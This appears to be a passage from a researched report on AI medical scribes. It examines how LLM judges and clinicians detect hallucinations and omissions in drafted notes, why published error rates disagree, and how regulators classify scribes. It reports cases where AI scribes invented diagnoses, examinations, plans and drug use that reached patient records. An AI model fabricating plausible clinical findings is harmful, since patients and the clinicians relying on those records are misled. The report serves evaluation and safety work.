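The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% overstates the effect of accepting inferences. In this case the second judge cleared ten claims that the first had flagged, but five of them only translate plain words into medical terms, such as "emesis" for vomiting. Few clinicians would call those hallucinations. The researchers do not say how many of the cleared claims across all 100 notes were translations. Besides changing the criteria, they let the second judge look up medical terms in a reference database and compare each claim with facts from every section of the note.

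The match with the human annotators also does not show that the second judge was right, because the researchers compare only the averages, and two reviewers can both flag about 10% of claims but choose different ones. The researchers cite the colorectal cancer and the sulfonamide allergy as evidence that the second judge still catches real fabrications, but the note they print for this patient contains neither claim.

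That note does contain details that the transcript does not support. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentions, though it could have come from the chart. It also records a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. The patient had smoked for about fifteen years, but nobody asked how much, and fifteen years equals 15 pack-years only at a pack a day. The published comparison of the two judges covers neither detail.

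One argument for accepting inferences is that a note should record medical reasoning as well as what was said. The doctor in this example stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, the bacterium that causes many ulcers. Those decisions make little sense unless the doctor suspects an ulcer or something similar. The Augnito team adds that developers who penalise sound inferences may train their models to leave out diagnoses that other clinicians need.

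The case against accepting the diagnosis is that the doctor never names one and says, "We'll need to do some tests." The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "possible" or "suspected", so a colleague will read it as the doctor's conclusion. The second judge also accepted a referral to a specialist if symptoms persist, because guidelines recommend it. But nobody in the conversation proposed a referral, so the note records a plan the doctor did not make.

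The findings that language models invent are often plausible, so a judge that accepts whatever a clinician might reasonably infer will pass many of them. In the same case, the second judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs. The transcript contains no vital signs, and only someone in the room could have seen whether the patient was in distress.

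According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, quotes another Australian body's warning that these products can "fabricate diagnosis".

Researchers define hallucination differently. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts any diagnosis absent from the input as a hallucination, along with unsupported claims about cause or timing. One of the judge prompts in Fox and colleagues' study of LLM judges sets a middle standard, under which a statement is an error if it would give a clinician a meaningfully different understanding than the transcript supports. By this standard, "no murmurs, gallops, or rubs" is acceptable for a doctor's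 "heart sounds clear", but "stable angina" is not acceptable when the doctor has only ordered tests to find the cause of the chest pain. "Possible peptic ulcer" would probably pass, while "peptic ulcer disease" would probably fail.

The middle rule seems the best of the three for deciding whether a note is safe to sign, because it depends on what the next reader will believe. For comparing pipelines, counting inferred findings separately would be more useful. An early stage that infers an ulcer may pass on "peptic ulcer disease" as a plain fact, and a later stage without the transcript has no way to check whether anyone said it. A single hallucination rate does not show this, however reviewers classify the inference.

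### Why published rates disagree

Reviewers of the same notes can differ as much as models do. Fox and colleagues describe a preprint by Bergman and colleagues (2026), who all work for the scribe vendor they evaluated. In it, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. The gap could mean that the clinicians missed about three-quarters of the faulty notes, or that about three-quarters of the notes the automated reviewer flagged had no errors.

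In a second preprint from the same vendor, ten outside clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so adding more clinicians would not necessarily settle which errors are genuine.

Omissions made up 23% of all errors in the census, compared with 54%, 76%, 83% and 86% in four results from three earlier audits. One reason is that the panel upheld suspected omissions at only a quarter of the rate for suspected invented content. Had it upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have made up about 44% of the reports. The panel also did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note. This was the reason for ten of the 40 rejected omissions that were checked.

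The rest of the gap could come from the products, the consultations or the way people search for errors. The difference nearly disappears when measured as the share of notes with an omission. The census found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and physicians who assessed their own AI-drafted notes in another study reported omissions in 18%.

Three error rates of about 31% measure different things, and their agreement is a coincidence. On the simplest assumption, CREOLA's results imply that about 31% of 25-sentence notes contain a hallucination. The census found errors in 31.3% of notes, but that includes omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's study in which reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question and reported hallucinations in 31% of AI-drafted notes. The same reviewers reported them in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote about the same visits.

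Fox and colleagues found discrepancies in all 98 of the reference notes they audited. This does not show that clinicians are three times as error-prone as scribes, because the audit used different instructions and no panel tried to refute its results. The census included no clinician-written notes, so it cannot show whether a scribe's note is better or worse than the one it replaces.

*Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of earlier evaluations, found that none of them had used an established, published validation framework. Until there is one, readers can compare two error rates only if both studies state:

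- **What the rate is a share of.** It may be notes, sentences, claims or errors. A long note also has more chances to contain an error than a short one.
- **Which errors the reviewers looked for.** The census did not search for stigmatising language, so its lack of results on that subject does not mean the scribes avoided it.
- **How the reviewers treated borderline cases.** These include inferred findings, minor errors and facts under the wrong heading. One vendor reports that its notes capture 90.2% of the relevant information, but it counts only major or critical gaps as failures.
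- **What information everyone had.** A reviewer with only a transcript misses recognition errors, and a scribe without a patient record may invent a name.
- **How often the reviewers flag a correct note.** One version of the omission checker that Fox and colleagues built flagged a note if any fact was missing. It flagged 72% of the notes that they had left intact.
- **Which product version wrote the notes, and when.** The census could give only dates, because none of the vendors supplied a version number.

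According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but does not supply a standard for measuring it. A buyer could repeat the census on its own consultations, since the searches and reviews for all 565 notes cost only about $530 in model calls. It would need a large sample, because the 95% confidence interval with 115 notes ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

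## Clinicians as the final check in live use

In ordinary use, a clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The clinician is the last stage of the pipeline and the only one with first-hand knowledge of the visit. A doctor who never touched the patient's abdomen can delete "abdomen soft, not tender", whereas automated correction usually relies on the transcript alone. The doctor can also correct some errors in the transcript itself.

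In the earlier two-stage formula, s is the chance that a false finding survives the clinician's final reading. Most of the evidence from real clinics relates to s only indirectly. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies of speech recognition and scribes and found that fewer assessed accuracy and clinical risk than measured time and workload.

### What 31 physicians found in their own drafts

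*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians, mostly in family practice and internal medicine, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked 356 of the drafts for four kinds of error and rated each error's severity from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

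The survey defined a hallucination as inaccurate information that nobody had discussed. An accidental inclusion was something people had discussed but the draft should have left out or attributed to someone else. In one case, the draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Bias meant wording or omissions that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

| Error | Drafts with the error | Rated 4 or 5 | Share of these errors rated 4 or 5 |
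| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 | 11% |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 | 22% |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 | 15% |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 50% |

About a third of the drafts had at least one error. As in CREOLA, hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious. The errors rated 4 included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

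If the 356 drafts were typical, about 870 of the 7,545 drafts contained a hallucination, and about 190 contained a serious one. The pilot did not measure how many of these hallucinations remained after the physicians signed the drafts.

Two features of the scoring make the drafts look slightly safer than they were. First, the results count a severity of 0 as "no concerns", although the published examples of that rating include advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave. Second, the team combined the ratings into a quality score out of 4, which falls by 0.2 for each point of severity, so a draft whose only error has the maximum severity of 5 still scores 3.0. Only 11 drafts scored below 3, although 19 had an error rated 4 or 5.

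### What a note's own author can miss

A note's author has seen the patient and knows the plan, and so is well placed to judge the note. But in this pilot the same physician both judged the note and served as the final check, so a false finding the physician overlooked appears in neither the error count nor the list of corrections.

Suppose a draft contains five false findings, and the physician notices and removes three. Counting only the errors the physician noticed, the share that survived review (s) is 0. A second reviewer with the recording would find the other two and put s at 2/5, or 0.4.

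Physicians may also have forgotten details of the visit by the time they give a rating. Half of the ratings came more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter came more than 21 hours after. By then the physician may have seen many other patients. A false "denies chest pain" is especially easy to accept, because physicians ask most patients about chest pain and most say no.

The survey's definition was also fairly lenient. A statement had to be both inaccurate and undiscussed to count as a hallucination, so correct inferences and lucky guesses were excluded.

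The physicians also rated fewer drafts than the team had asked for, with a median of 11 each against a target of 20. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the results, though the direction is unclear. Physicians may have skipped the survey when a draft needed a lot of work, or filled it in when something had annoyed them.

### Why edits are a poor count of corrections

For 960 of the notes, the scribe's vendor also supplied the share of words that physicians changed. The median was 9.0%, and physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. If errors were as common in those notes as in the rated drafts, about 46 went into the record with an error. The true number is probably lower, since physicians have less reason to edit a correct draft.

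The share of words changed is a poor measure of safety. Correcting "reports" to "denies" in a 400-word note alters 0.25% of the words, while rewriting an accurate paragraph in a preferred style can alter 20%. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of the words, the most of any specialty with data, yet they reported no errors above severity 0 in the 26 drafts they rated.

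A second pilot shows the same mismatch. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians at a medical group in Hawaii who used Abridge's scribe from December 2024 to February 2025. The clinicians produced more than 25,600 notes and rated 494. The study had no comparison group.

Clinicians gave 418 of the notes (84.6%) one of the top two scores for accuracy, according to the counts in the paper's table, though the figure in its text is 86.6%. They gave 23 notes (4.7%) one of the bottom two scores. The accuracy question mentioned hallucinations only as an example, so the ratings do not show how many notes contained a hallucination.

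The clinicians rated 200 notes "extremely" accurate, but only 104 notes needed no editing. At least 96 of these "extremely" accurate notes therefore needed edits.

Among frequent users, time spent on notes fell from 7.1 to 5.6 minutes per appointment, while the notes grew 7% longer. Clinicians probably saved much of this time by typing less. The figures combine typing and checking, so they cannot show whether clinicians read the longer notes carefully.

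In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the finished versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. Clinicians had edited all 200. Of 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Some passages fell into more than one group.

Some of these edits appear to correct errors. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives a proper dose for an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. Others removed symptoms that nothing in the visit seemed to support, or softened "due to" to "likely due to". In one note, a clinician replaced a firm diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug rash after a negative test.

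Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the drafts or the finished notes were correct. The edits suggest that clinicians catch some false findings, but comparing the drafts with the finished notes cannot reveal a false finding that a clinician left in the note.

### How many false findings survive

Researchers could measure s directly by planting known false findings in drafts, having clinicians correct the drafts, and counting what remains. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* came close to this by accident. In an audit of 50 model-written drafts, one listed a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians had each worked from that draft. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in.

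That puts s at one in six, or 17%. If the six were a random sample of physicians, the true value could be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. The error was also conspicuous, and more of the physicians would probably have missed a false but routine denial of a symptom.

The same audit found six omissions. The six physicians had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same fact. The researchers take this as a sign that the missing facts were unimportant, which may be right. It also suggests that clinicians often won't restore a missing fact, because they are unlikely to notice the absence of something they would not have written down.

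O'Kane and colleagues cite a more encouraging result for notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers may catch fewer of a language model's false findings, because these usually fit the rest of the note, whereas a misheard word often alerts the reader by leaving a sentence that makes no sense.

Careful checking also takes time. The review reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At 20 visits a day, that would be an hour and a half of editing.

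Clinicians may find it harder to keep checking drafts carefully as the drafts improve. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) lists timely review of all AI summaries among the ways to manage the risks of AI scribes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the Commission also warns of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's output as accurate and complete. *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated* (Cockburn, 2026) quotes Elizabeth Deveny, head of the Consumers Health Forum of Australia, as saying there is evidence that people check closely for the first few weeks and then stop.

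In the same article, Sean Stevens, a GP in Perth who advises a scribe company, says that three years ago every transcription needed several corrections, and that now only one in three or four needs any. The software has very likely improved, but a doctor who checked less closely would also make fewer corrections, so the trend alone doesn't show that signed notes have become more accurate.

Better drafts and less effective review could cancel out. In a made-up example, drafts improve from 0.4 false findings per note to 0.1, but the share that clinicians miss, s, rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Signed notes then average 0.04 false findings both before and after the change.

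### Notes that people write themselves

Clinicians make mistakes in their own notes too, so the useful comparison is between an AI scribe's draft that a clinician has corrected and a note the clinician wrote alone. Most available studies instead compare uncorrected drafts with human-written notes.

In the vendor's study mentioned earlier (Palm et al., 2025), 31% of AI notes contained a hallucination, compared with 20% of physicians' notes. To match the physicians' rate, clinicians would have had to clear the hallucinations from about 35% of the affected AI drafts without adding any. The emergency physicians did much better than that with their one draft. If clinicians in practice come anywhere near the emergency physicians' performance, signed AI notes may contain no more false findings than notes that physicians write themselves.

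The 20% may also overstate how often physicians invent things, since their notes can include facts from the chart or from a silent examination.

A comparison by Reddy and colleagues (2026) was less favourable to the software. According to RT Magazine, it tested 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians, including physicians and nurse care managers, using recordings of standardised visits. UW Medicine reports that 30 raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the human notes higher in every case. The scores covered ten aspects of quality, such as accuracy, usefulness and organisation, so they do not measure how many false findings either group produced.

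Other studies have found the opposite about quality. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI notes tend to score well for organisation and thoroughness, and that reviewers often prefer them. Their paper also cites a direct comparison in which AI notes left out less than clinicians' notes but contained more irrelevant detail and more hallucinations.

A note can therefore be better overall and still contain more false statements. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of UK GPs, found that 55% of the 141 doctors who used scribes rated the output better than standard notes. In the same group, 32% said that errors occurred often or always, though they could report only the errors they noticed.

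### Errors that reached patients

Some false findings do get past the signing clinician. The table lists five published cases from England and Australia.

| In the record or letter | What the patient or source says | Kind of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demyelination, a form of nerve damage | The test result was "null demyelination" | Distortion |
| A drug with a similar name | The doctor had prescribed a different drug | Distortion |
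| Advice to continue Prozac | The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it | Invention |
| (Missing) Advice to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine | The consultant gave this advice | Omission |
| Small regular doses of psychedelic mushrooms | The patient had never taken them | Invention, or misheard speech |

The first four come from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, and appeared in the press on 31 August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) repeats the Guardian's account of them in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Healthwatch had published its own findings in July. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports a commissioned poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from people who chose to send them in.

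One of those people, a patient who was also a healthcare professional, recognised a false diagnosis in a summary. The service first told the patient it was a typo, but eventually corrected it. Healthwatch heard several accounts of patients noticing errors that staff had missed, and warns that such errors may stay in the record if patients do not catch them.

The mushroom case comes from Australia. According to Cockburn, Rebecca Green agreed to let a urologist use a scribe. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, Green read the urologist's letter to the family doctor. It said that Green was microdosing mushrooms and that this could explain earlier bleeding around the kidneys. Green was receiving workers' compensation and feared that a mention of illegal drugs could affect the claim.

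The letter contained a false finding and a medical explanation built on it. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter but could not establish how the claim got in. He or she wrote only that it seemed to come from an error in "dictation or transcription". Speech recognition may have misheard something, or a language model may have invented the whole passage. Either way, a careful reading before the letter went out should have caught the error.

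Tracing such errors is often impossible. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, a discussion paper published in July 2026, examined seven scribe vendors in Australia. Most, if not all, say they discard the audio as soon as the software has transcribed it.

Press coverage in August took its most striking examples from the same paper, including a breast cancer recorded on the wrong side and a missing "not" that recorded a patient as having epilepsy. Doctors had described these errors at a webinar held by Avant, a medical defence organisation; Digital Rights Watch did not find them itself. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* reports another example from the webinar, a record of a complete neurological examination that never took place. The doctors had noticed these errors at some point, so many may never have reached a signed record.

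The cases from patients are better evidence that the final check fails, but they don't show how often, because they include only errors that a patient read, understood and reported. Patients are likely to notice a disease they don't have or a drug they don't take, but much less likely to notice a wrong blood value or a recorded denial of a symptom nobody asked about.

### How regulators class scribes

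According to Stanciuc, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had not classed AI scribes as medical devices by the end of August 2026. But Digital Rights Watch cites a study in which makers claimed that nine of 118 scribes available to UK clinicians were Class I devices, the lowest-risk category. Six of the nine were on the MHRA's register.

Cockburn reports that about a dozen scribes were available in Australia in August 2026, none of them approved by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, although some were claimed to offer clinical suggestions and so may have needed approval. Australia's health practitioner regulator requires clinicians to check everything a scribe produces.
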